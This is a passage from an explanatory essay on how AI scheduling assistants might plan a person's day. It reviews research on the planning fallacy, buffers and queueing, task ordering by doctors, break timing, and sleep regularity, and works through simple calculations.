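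Everything so far has assumed that people plan by the clock, but some prefer not to. The researchers Tamar Avnet and Anne-Laure Sellier distinguish clock time, when people start and stop activities at set hours, from event time, when they move on once the current activity feels finished. For example, a clock-time person eats lunch at noon, while an event-time person eats when hungry. Most people mix the two.

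Avnet and Sellier (2011), in *Clock time vs. event time*, argue that people choose clock time when they want to be efficient and event time when they want to do a task well. In one of their experiments, participants solved more maths problems when the scheduling style matched their state of mind. Love, in *Is it better to live in ‘clock time’ or ‘event time’?*, describes a similar study that first measured people's usual preference. People who preferred clock time did better on a test with a visible time limit, and people who preferred event time did better without one. Both groups took about the same time to finish.

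People may enjoy activities more when they follow event time. Sellier and Avnet (2014), in *So what if the clock strikes?*, report experiments in which people who followed clock time were less able to savour positive emotions and more inclined to think that chance or fate controls events. The researchers suggest that relying on an outside signal weakens people's sense that their own actions matter. In a hot yoga class that Love describes, people who held each pose for a set number of minutes, with a clock in the room, reported less positive emotion and found the poses harder than people who didn't know how long each pose would last.

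Much of this evidence comes from two collaborators, and Sellier strongly prefers event time herself. Still, the evidence suggests a weakness in automatic schedulers. Motion won't schedule a task without a duration, so it effectively requires every user to plan by the clock. An event-time user might do better with a short ordered list and a few fixed appointments. They might also want a reminder at the end of the day, because Avnet says event-time people sometimes don't know when to stop.

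### What happens to time that people save?

If an assistant saves someone an hour, the effect on how they feel depends on how they use it. Sharif and colleagues cite 2017 research by Whillans and others in which half of Americans spent money to avoid chores such as cooking and shopping, and they note that buying time this way has been linked to greater happiness. Osin and Boniwell suspect that the benefit depends on why people value the time and what they do with it. A person who hires a cleaner has usually chosen which chore to give up and may already have plans for the afternoon, but someone whose assistant speeds up their email hasn't made that choice.

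In five laboratory and field studies, *Spending Windfall ("Found") Time on Hedonic versus Utilitarian Activities* (2023) found that people spent more of their unexpected free time on enjoyable activities than on useful ones, but not when they knew about the free time in advance. Rutgers University's *Why a Canceled Meeting Feels so Liberating* reports that an hour gained unexpectedly feels longer than 60 minutes.

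An automatic scheduler could easily take this pleasure away. When a 15:00 meeting is cancelled, the scheduler may move a task into the gap before the user notices. A better rule might be to tell the user the hour is free and fill it only when asked.

Over longer periods, saving time has not reliably made people feel less rushed. Osin and Boniwell note that working hours have fallen over the past century, yet people feel they have less time to spare. Americans gained leisure between 1965 and 2005, but the share of their time spent on pleasant activities hardly changed. Osin and Boniwell also warn of "time deepening", in which people free up an hour or two, fill it with more activities, and end up feeling more hurried. These broad trends have many possible causes, so they don't prove that saving time is useless.

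AI tools raise the same problem at work. Suppose an assistant drafts a report in 15 minutes that would have taken its user an hour. The user could finish 45 minutes earlier, take on another task or spend the time correcting the draft. If the manager notices the time saved and assigns more work, the user's day is as full as before and may be more tiring. Microsoft's trial of protected time had a more hopeful result, as workers worked less after hours.

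Studies that report only how many hours an AI tool saves don't show how the saved time affects the way people feel. A more useful trial would give the tool to some workers at random, and have everyone keep time diaries and report how rushed they feel. Comparing the two groups would show whether people with the tool stopped work earlier and whether they felt any less rushed.

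## How much slack does a plan need to hold?

Even someone who cares only about getting things done needs a buffer for tasks that run over. The size of the buffer depends mainly on how far off the person's estimates are and how much a task's length varies.

### How far off are people's estimates?

People tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, even when they know similar tasks have run late. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked students when they would finish various tasks and compared their predictions with the actual completion times.

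| Work | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 30% |
| School projects | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37% |
| Other projects, such as fixing a bicycle | 5.0 | 9.2 | 43% |
| Short computer assignment | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% |

The thesis students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it could, and fewer than half met even that date. The students believed their predictions and were, on average, 74% sure of finishing their school projects on time.

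Buehler and colleagues had another group of students think aloud while making such predictions. About 71% of their thoughts were about how they planned to do the work, only 3% were about what might go wrong, and hardly any were about past problems.

The researchers then tried a remedy on the computer assignment. Some students only recalled how earlier assignments had gone, which made little difference. Others also worked out when they would finish if this assignment went like the earlier ones, and described how that might happen. They predicted 7.0 days on average and took 7.0, because the guesses that were too early balanced those that were too late. A typical prediction was still off by 1.9 days, compared with 1.8 for students who had no help.

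A scheduler that records how long tasks take would probably have the same limit. It could learn to correct a user's 45-minute estimate to 54 minutes, but it still couldn't predict which task will take 40 minutes and which will take 70, so the buffer has to cover that remaining uncertainty.

Buehler and colleagues measured finishing dates, not working time, so these results don't mean that a 45-minute task will take an hour and a half. The computer assignment took only about an hour, so a student who finished it a day late had probably started late. An automatic scheduler might prevent some late starts just by giving the task a slot.

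*Backward planning* reviews later research showing that people underestimate how long many kinds of personal, academic and professional work take. People often estimate short tasks about right or allow too much time for them, while software projects of at least 100 hours have had a median overrun of about 20%. Estimating each part of a task separately sometimes helps, but it can also produce longer estimates that are no more accurate.

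People are also more optimistic when asked how much they can do in a short period than when asked how long a given task will take. An assistant should therefore probably ask "How long will the report take?" rather than "What can you finish before lunch?"

### The example day with overruns

The example day has 330 minutes for tasks that the user expects to take 45 minutes each. Suppose each task takes 54 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 15 minutes, so that about two-thirds of tasks take between 39 and 69 minutes. Suppose also that the overruns are independent, that meetings and lunch start and end on schedule, and that the user can pause a task for a meeting and resume it afterwards without losing time.

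With $n$ tasks, the total work averages $54n$ minutes. Its standard deviation is only $15\sqrt{n}$, not $15n$, because some tasks run short while others run long. If the total roughly follows a normal distribution, the chance of finishing everything by 17:00 is

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{330 - 54n}{15\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. For six tasks, the fraction is $6/36.7 = 0.16$, which gives a probability of 56%.

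| Tasks planned | Average total work | Standard deviation | Chance of finishing by 17:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 378 minutes | 40 minutes | 11% |
| 6 | 324 minutes | 37 minutes | 56% |
| 5 | 270 minutes | 34 minutes | 96% |

Adding a sixth task cuts the chance of the day ending on time from near certainty to about half. With six tasks, the calendar shows an hour of slack, but overruns use up 54 minutes of it on average.

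An average overrun of 20% may be too high for short, familiar tasks. If the user's estimates were right on average and the standard deviation stayed at 15, the chance of finishing would be 65% with seven tasks and 95% with six. A scheduler that only counts tasks would choose the seven-task plan, which would still run late about one day in three.

Better estimates alone don't solve the problem either. A scheduler that has learned the true average of 54 minutes per task can still fit six tasks into 330 minutes, because they take 324 minutes on average. Its forecast of the average day would be accurate, but the plan would still run late 44% of the time.

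Overruns are also unlikely to be independent. A bad night's sleep or a morning of interruptions can slow down every task that day. If $r$ is the correlation between any two tasks' durations, the standard deviation of the total becomes

$$15\sqrt{n(1 + (n-1)r)}$$

With a correlation of 0.3, the chance of finishing falls from 96% to 89% for five tasks and from 56% to 54% for six. For seven tasks it rises from 11% to 23%, because finishing an overfull plan takes an unusually good day, and correlation makes both very good and very bad days more common. For someone with a sensible plan of five tasks, the main effect is that late days become about three times as frequent.

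Planning too many tasks doesn't necessarily reduce the number that get done. Someone who works down a list and stops at 17:00 may finish just as many from a list of seven as from a list of five. Overplanning causes problems when a colleague is waiting for the unfinished task, or when the scheduler has to move it to tomorrow and push something else back. With some slack in the plan, the user can make promises they can usually keep.

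### Why delay grows so fast as a schedule fills

So far we have assumed that the user knows the full task list in the morning. When new work arrives during the day, slack also determines how long that work waits.

In the simplest single-queue model, one worker handles tasks in the order they arrive. Tasks arrive at random moments, and their durations vary widely, following an exponential distribution. If $\rho$ is the share of time the worker is busy, the average wait before a task starts, measured in average task lengths, is

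$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

To see why, let $T$ be the average time from a task's arrival to its completion, measured in task lengths. Tasks arrive at a rate of $\rho$ per task length, so on average $\rho T$ tasks are waiting or in progress. With exponential durations, a task in progress still has a full task length left on average, so it counts as a whole task. A new task waits for all of these and then takes one task length itself, so $T = \rho T + 1$. Solving gives $T = 1/(1-\rho)$, and subtracting the task's own length leaves an average wait of $\rho/(1-\rho)$.

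| Share of time busy | Average wait in task lengths | With 54-minute tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 3.6 hours |
| 90% | 9 | 8.1 hours |
| 95% | 19 | 17.1 hours |

The formula is busy time divided by slack. Going from 80% to 90% busy adds an eighth to the work but halves the slack. A backlog can shrink only when there is slack, and a quiet half hour on Monday can't be saved for a rush on Tuesday. At 100% there is no stable average, and the backlog keeps growing.

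A person's day differs from this model, mostly in ways that shorten the delays. People know many of their tasks in advance and can space them out. They can also do urgent tasks first or turn down a task. The table gives long-run averages, and a queue that starts each morning nearly empty may not get that long before the day ends.

Task lengths also usually vary less than in the model. A standard extension multiplies the wait by $(1 + c^2)/2$, where $c$ is the standard deviation of task length divided by its average. In the example day, $c$ is 15/54, so the waits are a little over half as long. They still rise steeply, from about 2 task lengths at 80% busy to about 10 at 95%.

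People also change how they work as pressure builds. Batt and Terwiesch (2012), in *Docs Under Load*, found both speedups and slowdowns in treatment as the number of patients waiting in a hospital emergency department changed. The simple model leaves this out because it uses the same average task length however long the queue is. It therefore overstates the delay if a rushed person works faster, and understates the delay if they keep switching between tasks and lose their place.

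Workers may also build in their own slack. Chan, a health economist at Stanford University, found that doctors accepted fewer patients near the end of a shift. They also spent less time on the patients they accepted then, which raised the cost of care. Chan weighed the doctors' time against the cost of that care and concluded that they were slacking off by roughly the right amount. This is a reason for a scheduler not to schedule a new task at 16:40 just because the calendar is open until 17:00.

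### The hospital that kept an operating room open

A well-known example of slack improving efficiency comes from *Scarcity*, a book by Sendhil Mullainathan and Eldar Shafir, and is retold on the blog of the calendar company DayBack. A Missouri hospital had 32 operating rooms, all fully booked, but about 20% of its operations were unplanned. Emergencies therefore kept displacing scheduled patients, and staff sometimes operated at 2 a.m. After the hospital left one room unscheduled, it could perform 7 to 11% more operations, and the number performed after 3 p.m. fell by nearly half.

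Dempsey (2008), who had been the hospital's vice-president for surgical and emergency services, gives a first-hand account that differs in some details. The hospital, St. John's in Springfield, had 26 operating rooms in its main building and eight for day surgery. A group of trauma surgeons gave up their reserved time for a 30-day trial, and the new arrangement began in November 2002. Nobody could book the room until 6 a.m. on the day of surgery, when staff assigned urgent cases to it by medical priority.

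The hospital wanted the room in use no more than 60% of the time so that it could still take the next emergency. Dempsey reports that surgery between 7 a.m. and 1:30 p.m. grew by 5.1%, the need for rooms after 3 p.m. fell by 45%, and overtime eventually dropped from almost 6% to 2.3%.

Some of the 5.1% may have been operations that used to take place in the evening, so it isn't clear how many extra patients the hospital treated at first. Dempsey also says volume grew by 33% over five years, but the hospital made other changes in that time, including spreading planned admissions more evenly across the week. There was no comparison hospital, and by 2008 Dempsey worked for a company that specialised in patient flow. Still, setting aside capacity for emergencies could plausibly have moved work out of the evening, which would be a large benefit even if the total volume hadn't changed.

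A personal assistant could easily copy the booking rule by keeping an hour of each day closed to planned tasks until that morning, then using it only for overruns and urgent requests. Without the rule, an automatic scheduler would probably fill the hour days in advance, much as the surgeons' bookings had filled the operating rooms.

### One shared buffer or one after each task?

Suppose the user plans five tasks and wants a 95% chance that each one fits its own slot. Each slot then needs about 25 minutes on top of the average task length of 54 minutes, which adds up to 123 minutes of buffer. The five slots would take 393 minutes and wouldn't fit into the day. If the tasks share one buffer instead, 55 minutes gives a 95% chance that all five are done by the end of the day, because time left over from a short task can go to a long one.

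Sharing a buffer saves less time when overruns are correlated. With a correlation of 0.3, the shared buffer has to be about 82 minutes. If every task ran over by the same amount on the same days, it would have to be 123 minutes, and sharing would save nothing.

A shared buffer at the end of the day also doesn't help a colleague waiting at 10:00. In the example day, a task that starts at 9:00 has about a one-in-three chance of running into the 10:00 meeting. That hardly matters if the user can easily stop halfway, but if they are on a call with a client, they need a buffer before the meeting. A reasonable plan keeps a small buffer before appointments that can't move and pools the remaining slack.

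Hospitals face a similar choice between keeping one operating room for emergencies and reserving some time in every room. In a simulation of Erasmus MC, a hospital in Rotterdam, reserving time in every room meant that emergency patients waited an average of 8 minutes instead of 74, and overtime was a fifth lower. The hospital closed its emergency operating room.

In practice, the result was different. *Dedicated operating room for emergency surgery generates more utilization, less overtime* (van Veen-Berkx, Elkhuizen and colleagues, 2015) compared three university medical centres using records of 467,522 operations. Overtime rose at the centre that closed its emergency operating room and fell at the two that kept theirs. Those two also made better use of their operating rooms and had a smaller share of cancellations due to emergencies. The centres may have differed in other ways, and *Emergency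 Operating Room or Not?* notes that there is no agreement on which policy works best.

The simulation depended on every department leaving its reserved time alone, though each could gain by filling it. That may be part of why it failed to predict what happened. Small buffers in a personal calendar are easy to lose in the same way. They are harder to protect than one visible block because ten spare minutes look like room for a quick email.

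### How much slack is left for the user?

The user in the example day wanted 90 minutes of slack. If all 90 minutes are meant to stay free, the plan needs a buffer for overruns on top of them. Five tasks appear to leave 105 minutes, but average overruns reduce that to 60, and the chance of keeping the full 90 is about 19%. With four tasks, an average of 114 minutes remains after overruns, and the chance is 79%.

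Planning four tasks a day instead of five works only if no more than four new ones arrive on an average day. Otherwise the backlog grows however well the assistant arranges the timetable, and the user has to turn down work or accept that some of it will never get done.

These calculations can show what the user would give up to keep 90 minutes free, but not whether the user should want 90 minutes, 20 or a whole afternoon, or how often it is acceptable to finish late. Two people with the same job, meetings and overruns need the same buffer for the same chance of finishing on time. But if both have an hour left at 16:00, one may be happy to start another task while the other would rather go home.

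## Should the assistant choose the order of tasks and the timing of breaks?

Once a plan holds a sensible number of tasks, someone still has to decide their order and when to take breaks. Many people already make both decisions for themselves at work. Rattini (2023) notes in *Worker autonomy and performance* that this freedom is most common among knowledge workers, who are also the obvious customers for a scheduling assistant. An automatic scheduler takes over the choice of order and could easily take over the timing of breaks too by adding them to the calendar.

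The best evidence on order comes from medicine, where computers record when doctors start and finish each case.

### Radiologists who changed the order of their queue

In *Discretionary Task Ordering*, Ibanez, Clark and colleagues (2018) analysed 2.4 million diagnoses by radiologists who received scans in a set order but could read them in a different one. When the radiologists departed from the order, they tended to group similar cases together or pick ones they expected to finish quickly. Both habits made them slower overall, and picking the quick cases slowed them more. Experienced radiologists departed from the order more often, but doing so slowed them less.

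A simple comparison could have been misleading, because a tired doctor might both skip around the queue and work slowly. But cases reached the queues at random, so some queues happened to contain more cases that doctors were tempted to take out of order, regardless of the doctor's mood or skill. The researchers used this chance variation to estimate how working out of order affected speed.

The harm from picking quick cases is surprising because "shortest task first" is standard advice. Suppose three tasks take 15, 45 and 90 minutes. Someone who starts with the shortest finishes them after 15, 60 and 150 minutes, an average of 75. Someone who starts with the longest finishes them after 90, 135 and 150 minutes, an average of 125. The total time is the same, but people waiting for results get them sooner on average when the shortest task goes first.

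This arithmetic assumes that choosing takes no time. KC, Kouchaki and colleagues (2017), in a draft of *Task Selection and Workload*, suggest that the radiologists probably lost time searching for the case they wanted. If a scan takes four minutes to read and the radiologist spends 30 seconds finding it, each scan takes an eighth longer.

Grouping similar cases had the same problem. Doctors worked faster when similar cases reached them already grouped, but slowed down when they had to do the grouping themselves. This is the most useful result for an assistant, because software can sort a list almost instantly. An assistant that schedules four phone calls in a row could let its user benefit from repetition without spending time looking for similar tasks.

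### Emergency doctors who picked easier patients

In the emergency department that KC and colleagues studied, a nurse assessed each new patient, who then joined a shared electronic queue. Doctors chose whom to treat next from that queue, often while still looking after several other patients. The 2017 draft covers two years and more than 90,000 visits. The published version uses six years of data, but the draft gives more detail about the size of the effects.

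Busier doctors were more likely to choose easier patients. With each extra patient already in a doctor's care, the odds that the next one would be easy rose by 18%. About 18% of patients were easy cases, so one extra patient would raise the chance of choosing an easy case from 18% to about 21%, and five would raise it to about a third.

The published version of *Task Selection and Workload* (2020) reports that doctors who picked easy patients saw more people but got through less work, after adjusting for how complex the patients were. The draft's model implies that, with an average workload of about four patients, an easy patient stays roughly half as long as a harder one, so in the short run a doctor who picks easy patients can discharge more people in a shift.

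The long-run results were also worse. In the draft, KC and colleagues split the doctors in half by how strongly they turned to easy patients when busy. The half with the stronger habit took 5.6% longer per patient after allowing for difficulty, or about 11 minutes on an average stay of 3.2 hours. That half also produced about 6% less billable work per patient. In the published version, doctors' speed improved less with experience of easy cases than of hard ones.

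A lack of practice with hard cases could explain the slower work, but doctors who are already slow or unsure of themselves may also turn to easy patients when the department fills up. The researchers studied only one hospital and compared doctors who had chosen their own habits, and the nurse's assessment sorted patients into just two levels of difficulty. The long-run result is therefore weaker evidence about cause and effect than the radiology result.

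Choosing easy patients also had a benefit. Doctors who did so had more even treatment times, probably because they avoided complicated cases when already stretched. Someone with a packed afternoon might reasonably choose easy tasks for the same reason.

KC and colleagues also tested the habit in a laboratory. In the draft's main experiment, 232 people spent three minutes copying out a text, and half of them also had to count certain words in a song. Everyone then chose between an easy and a difficult version of a word puzzle. 14% of the busier group chose the difficult version, compared with 39% of the others.

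The reason is less clear. The draft's explanation is the good feeling that comes from finishing things, while the published version's is fatigue and a sense of progress. But in the draft's experiment, the busier group felt less satisfaction with their work and less sense of progress than the others. That result is more consistent with tired people looking for relief than with people enjoying a run of success.

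Another reason to be careful with the laboratory results is that researchers have accused Francesca Gino, one of the paper's authors, of manipulating data in other work, which she denies. Many Co-Authors, a project in which Gino's co-authors record who collected the data for their joint papers, has an entry for this one. An entry is not evidence of a problem with the data, but an independent repeat of the experiment would be useful.

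Some emergency departments no longer let doctors choose their patients. *The durability of operational improvements with rotational patient assignment* describes a system in which an algorithm assigns each patient to a doctor, and notes that earlier research linked the system to better operational results in its first year. That research compared one hospital before and after the change, so it can't rule out other causes. The result is still consistent with the other two studies, because the system removes both the search for the next patient and the temptation to pick easy cases.

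### Do these results apply to a personal to-do list?

The radiologists and emergency doctors had a steady supply of fairly similar cases, and someone else suffered if a doctor chose badly. A set order makes sense in that kind of work. There are several reasons to expect different results with a personal list, which may contain a tax form, a birthday present and a difficult email to a landlord.

The time spent choosing what to do next matters much less when tasks are long. A minute spent deciding adds only about 2% to a 45-minute task, so the delay that probably slowed the radiologists would be almost negligible. It would still matter for someone answering 60 short emails.

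The user also knows things that the assistant doesn't. They may have slept badly, or know that the call to the landlord will upset them for an hour. A radiologist has such days too, but reading one scan rather than another probably affects the rest of the day less.

The order of tasks can also be part of a person's preferred pace. Someone who likes to water the plants before starting on the accounts may finish a little later. If nobody is waiting for the accounts, an assistant has little reason to object.

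The doctors' tendency to put off hard tasks when busy may apply better to the assistant's users. A user can finish six small tasks a day while an important report waits all week. Unlike the doctors, who had colleagues to take the difficult patients, the user has nobody else to write the report.

An assistant could try to prevent this with a standard scheduling rule that takes importance into account. Give each task a duration $d$ and a weight $w$ for how much each minute of delay costs. If task A goes just before task B, B waits an extra $d_A$ minutes, at a cost of $w_B d_A$. If B goes first, the cost is $w_A d_B$. A should therefore go first when $w_B d_A$ is less than $w_A d_B$, which is the same as

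$$\frac{w_A}{d_A} > \frac{w_B}{d_B}$$

Applying this to every neighbouring pair puts the tasks in descending order of $w/d$. In the earlier example, suppose the 90-minute task is a report with a weight of 10 and the other tasks have a weight of 1. The ratio is 0.11 for the report, 0.07 for the 15-minute task and 0.02 for the 45-minute task, so the report goes first even though it is the longest. If all the weights are equal, the shortest task goes first.

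The rule needs weights that few people could state with confidence. It also assumes that a task takes the same amount of time whenever the person does it. If the report takes 90 minutes at 9:00 but two hours at 16:00, the assistant has to know that. These are good reasons to treat the calculated order as a suggestion, at least until the assistant has good data on its user.

As another remedy, KC and colleagues propose breaking hard tasks into smaller parts with clear endings. "Write the report" could become "draft the introduction" and "check the figures". The user would get the satisfaction of finishing something without leaving the report until last. An assistant could suggest the parts and let the user decide which to do first.

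### Breaks by the clock or by choice

Experiments on breaks are closer to an assistant's work, because most of them involve people studying alone at a computer. They usually compare some version of the Pomodoro technique, in which people work for 25 minutes, rest for five and repeat, with letting people rest whenever they feel like it.

*How to study and when to take a break* (Biwer, Wiradhany and colleagues, 2023) compares three groups of students in 2020, during the pandemic. One group studied for 24 minutes at a time with six-minute breaks, another for 12 minutes with three-minute breaks, and the third chose its own study and break times. The students who chose for themselves worked for longer stretches and took longer breaks, but didn't seem to get more done. They were also more tired, more distracted and less motivated.

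Anique de Bruin, one of the researchers, suggests that deciding when to stop is tiring, so a timer leaves people with more energy for their work. If this were generally true, an assistant should schedule breaks for almost everyone, but two later experiments that de Bruin also worked on gave different results.

In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Self-Regulated, Pomodoro, and Flowtime Break-Taking Techniques Among Students*, Smits, Wenzel and de Bruin (2025) had 94 psychology students work on their own tasks for two hours. One group chose their own breaks and another followed the usual Pomodoro times. A third group used Flowtime, in which people decide when to take a break but its length depends on how long they have worked. Their breaks lasted five minutes after up to 25 minutes of study, eight minutes after 25 to 50, and ten minutes after more than 50.

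The groups did not clearly differ in how much they finished or in their average fatigue. Over the two hours, though, fatigue rose faster and motivation fell faster in the Pomodoro group than among students who chose their own breaks. The fatigue result was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

Göksu, Wiradhany and de Bruin (2026), in *When to Take a Break*, gave 176 students the same text about groundwater and climate change, and then a 20-question test. Half had a three-minute break after every 12 minutes of reading, and half took breaks when they liked. The students who chose their own breaks felt more energetic, focused and motivated.

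| Experiment | Fixed breaks | Work done, fixed or own breaks | Fatigue | Other feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biwer and colleagues | 6 minutes after 24, or 3 after 12 | No clear difference | Lower with fixed breaks | Better with fixed breaks |
| Smits and colleagues | 5 minutes after 25 | 69% or 70% of planned tasks | Similar on average, but may rise faster with fixed breaks | Motivation fell faster with fixed breaks |
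| Göksu and colleagues | 3 minutes after 12 | 12.9 or 12.2 correct answers out of 20 | No clear difference | Better with own breaks |

None of the three experiments found a clear effect on output, but they could have missed a modest one. Smits and colleagues' figures are compatible with a difference of about ten percentage points in either direction. In the reading experiment, fixed breaks could have been slightly worse than chosen ones or up to about one and a half questions better. The test was also not very reliable, which makes a real difference harder to detect.

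The conflicting results on mood are harder to explain. Göksu and colleagues think their students may have valued the freedom to choose. Many students on the fixed schedule complained that it broke their concentration and that three minutes was too short to make tea or go to the toilet. Most complaints were about this particular schedule rather than timed breaks in general.

Session length may also matter. The students in the reading experiment studied for only about 37 minutes on average, and most of those who could choose when to take breaks took just one. They had little chance to work too long without a break, which is the mistake a timer is most likely to prevent. Someone who works through a whole afternoon without getting up might benefit more from fixed breaks.

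The timing of the mood ratings could also have affected the result. Students rated their mood only after a break, and those who chose their own breaks had just rested at a time that suited them. But the researchers also excluded 18 students who didn't follow the fixed schedule properly, roughly one in six of that group. If those students disliked the schedule most, the real difference in mood was larger than the reported one.

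The exclusions also show that a timer doesn't guarantee breaks. *Romadoro* (2021), a browser extension, added four types of nudge to a Pomodoro timer to encourage people to take the recommended breaks. Users might also skip breaks that an assistant puts on their calendar, especially if they are behind schedule.

Students in a lecture can't choose their own breaks, so the only question is how to space them. The University of Maine at Presque Isle's *Sustaining student concentration* describes a study that compared a 90-second break every ten minutes with a single ten-minute break halfway through a 90-minute class. Students with the short breaks did better on quizzes at the end of the sessions. This is a reason for an assistant to add short pauses to a long training course or video call. The result is weak evidence about someone writing alone, who can stop at the end of a paragraph.

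An assistant could also predict when a break would be welcome, so that neither a timer nor the user has to decide. *Optimizing for Happiness and Productivity* (Kaur et al., 2020) used workers' computer activity, moods and tasks to predict when they should carry on, change task or rest. The workers generally thought the suggestions were well timed. Today's agents can draw on much more information, so the accuracy of a 2020 model is a poor guide to what they could do. But well-timed suggestions may not make the user any less tired at 17:00, so a new trial would need to measure fatigue and output as well as whether people liked the timing.

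### A plan the user can change

An assistant can also propose a plan and let the user change it. The best-known evidence for this approach comes from forecasting.

People often refuse to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it forecasts better than they do. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016; journal version 2018) reports three studies on how to reduce this reluctance. Participants were paid partly for accuracy and chose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they made better forecasts as a result.

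People still preferred the adjustable algorithm when they could make only very small changes. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Massey and Simmons discussed why some control makes people more willing to use a model. Having some control seems to matter much more than the amount.

A user who can swap two tasks may therefore be more willing to follow the rest of the plan, which would help them if the assistant's order is good. But these studies tested forecasts, which have a right answer, and the algorithm was usually closer to it than the person was, so limiting how much people could change the forecasts protected them from their own mistakes. In a daily plan, the user may know better than the assistant. They might move the report to the morning because they think better then, or delete an errand because they no longer care about it.

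Users who have only a little control over a schedule may still feel that it is theirs and accept a day that is much too full. For example, an assistant might plan seven tasks and let the user move each one by only 15 minutes. To respect the user's pace, the assistant also has to let them remove tasks and lengthen breaks.

Nobody seems to have published a field test of adjustable plans for ordinary days. A useful one would randomly assign people a fixed plan, an adjustable plan or an unordered list. It would then compare what they finished, how tired they were and whether they were still using the assistant after a few months.

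### Who should decide what?

The case for letting the assistant choose the order is strongest for short, similar tasks with clear priorities, such as customer requests, expense claims and routine emails, particularly when other people are waiting. The user can work down the list without stopping to choose each task, and the assistant can group similar items. It should also make sure that hard items don't keep ending up at the bottom of the list.

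For long and varied tasks with no outside deadline, the person's own order is the better starting point. Nobody has shown that people choose this order well, but choosing takes little time compared with the work, and the person usually knows more than the assistant about their energy and what they feel like doing. The assistant can still help by pointing out when a task has been postponed, such as a report that has moved from Monday to Thursday.

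Most days contain both kinds of work, so an adjustable proposal is probably the best default. The evidence for it is indirect, since it comes from forecasting, but trying it takes little effort because a user who dislikes the proposed order can change it in a few seconds.

The timing of breaks has no clear effect on output, so how the person feels should count for most. An assistant could leave breaks to the user by default and offer a timer to people who tend to work too long without stopping. Because the experiments had mixed results on which approach feels better, it would make sense to try each for a week and ask the user how tired they are at the end of each day. Users who choose the timer should be able to set its intervals, since a three-minute break may be too short to make a cup of tea.

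## When should an assistant change the hour a person wakes?

The example day starts at 9:00, but a scheduler could add another task before then. An open slot at 7:30 looks the same on a calendar as one at 15:30, yet using it means the person has to get up earlier, and they will sleep less unless they also fall asleep earlier.

### The body clock and social jetlag

The body has an internal clock that makes people sleepy and alert at roughly the same times each day. Light keeps this clock aligned with day and night. Morning light tends to shift it earlier, and late evening light tends to shift it later, so a person who normally falls asleep at midnight can't just decide to fall asleep at 22:00.

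Chronotype is a person's natural tendency to sleep early or late. *Sleep and Psychosocial Risk Factors Associated with Social Jet Lag* notes that genes, environment and age influence it, and that teenagers and young adults are more likely to be evening types.

Work and school start at fixed hours, so many people sleep at different times on work days and free days. Researchers call this gap social jetlag and usually measure it as the difference between the midpoints of sleep on those days. Caliandro, Streng and colleagues (2021) report in *Social Jetlag and Related Risks for Human Health* that two-thirds of people who work or study in industrialised countries have some social jetlag. The gap is often modest. In *Population-representative study reveals cardiovascular and metabolic disease biomarkers*, it averaged 57 minutes for men and 50 for women.

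### A week with an earlier alarm

Suppose a user falls asleep at midnight on work nights and wakes to a 7:00 alarm. On Friday and Saturday nights, they sleep from 1:00 to 9:30. The midpoints of their sleep are 3:30 and 5:15, so their social jetlag is 1 hour 45 minutes. The assistant then finds a task for 7:30 every weekday and moves the alarm to 6:00.

| Plan | Work nights | Free nights | Sleep per week | Social jetlag |
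|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual week | 0:00–7:00 | 1:00–9:30 | 52 hours | 1 h 45 min |
| Earlier alarm, same bedtime | 0:00–6:00 | 1:00–10:00 | 48 hours | 2 h 30 min |
| Earlier alarm and bedtime | 23:00–6:00 | 1:00–9:30 | 52 hours | 2 h 45 min |
| Later weekday start, same hours every day | 0:00–7:30 | 0:00–7:30 | 52.5 hours | None |

In the second plan, the user gains five hours on weekday mornings, loses one to a longer lie-in and sleeps four hours less. A scheduler that only counts finished tasks would rate this as an improvement. In the third plan, the user sleeps as much as before, and the assistant has only moved waking hours from the evening to the morning.

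Which plan is more realistic may depend on whether the early start is a one-off. *Associations of work start time with objective sleep and health-related outcomes* (Ikeda, Kubo and colleagues, 2026) followed 143 Japanese workers for ten days. When workers started an hour earlier than usual, they got up about 14 minutes earlier but turned out the lights only 6 minutes earlier, and they slept slightly less. Those who usually started an hour earlier than others went to bed about 38 minutes earlier and didn't clearly sleep less.

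These differences are small, and most of the workers already started before 8:00. Early starts can reduce sleep by much more. *Circadian Rhythm and Sleep Disturbances in Young Adult Athletes* cites a study of rugby players who slept 6.7 hours when they had training at 7:00 and 8.9 hours when they had nothing scheduled in the morning.

### Is regular sleep healthier?

The fourth plan removes the social jetlag by keeping the same hours every day. The best-known evidence for this is *Sleep regularity is a stronger predictor of mortality risk than sleep duration* (Windred, Burns and colleagues, 2023). About 61,000 British adults, with an average age of 63, wore a motion sensor on their wrist for a week, and the researchers checked who died over the next six years or so.

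They scored each person on how often they were in the same state, asleep or awake, at times exactly 24 hours apart. If $p$ is the share of matching moments, the score is

$$\text{SRI} = 200p - 100$$

so perfect regularity scores 100 and a random pattern scores 0. The researchers divided people into five equal groups by score. About 4.6% of the least regular group died, compared with 2.4% of the most regular. After adjustment for age, smoking, income, exercise and several other factors, the risk of death in the four more regular groups was 20% to 30% lower than in the least regular one.

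Most of that difference lies between the least regular group and everyone else. The second-least regular group already had a 20% lower risk, and the most regular had a 30% lower risk. An assistant therefore has little reason to make a fairly regular person stricter about their alarm.

In the usual week, the user's sleep changes by 3.5 hours when the weekend starts and by another 3.5 when it ends, so 7 of the week's 168 hours don't match. If they slept soundly and never napped, they would score about 92 on this measure, which is in the most regular fifth. The earlier alarm would lower the score only to about 88, still in that fifth, despite the four hours of lost sleep. An assistant that tracked only regularity would therefore miss most of the damage.

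Regularity predicted deaths better than sleep duration did, but that doesn't make short sleep safe. In *The impact of sleep health on cardiovascular and all-cause mortality*, people who slept less than seven hours at irregular times had a 28% higher risk of death than people who slept seven to eight hours at regular times. People who slept less than seven hours at regular times had a 6% higher risk, which could easily be due to chance. The two estimates are too imprecise to show that regular hours make up for lost sleep.

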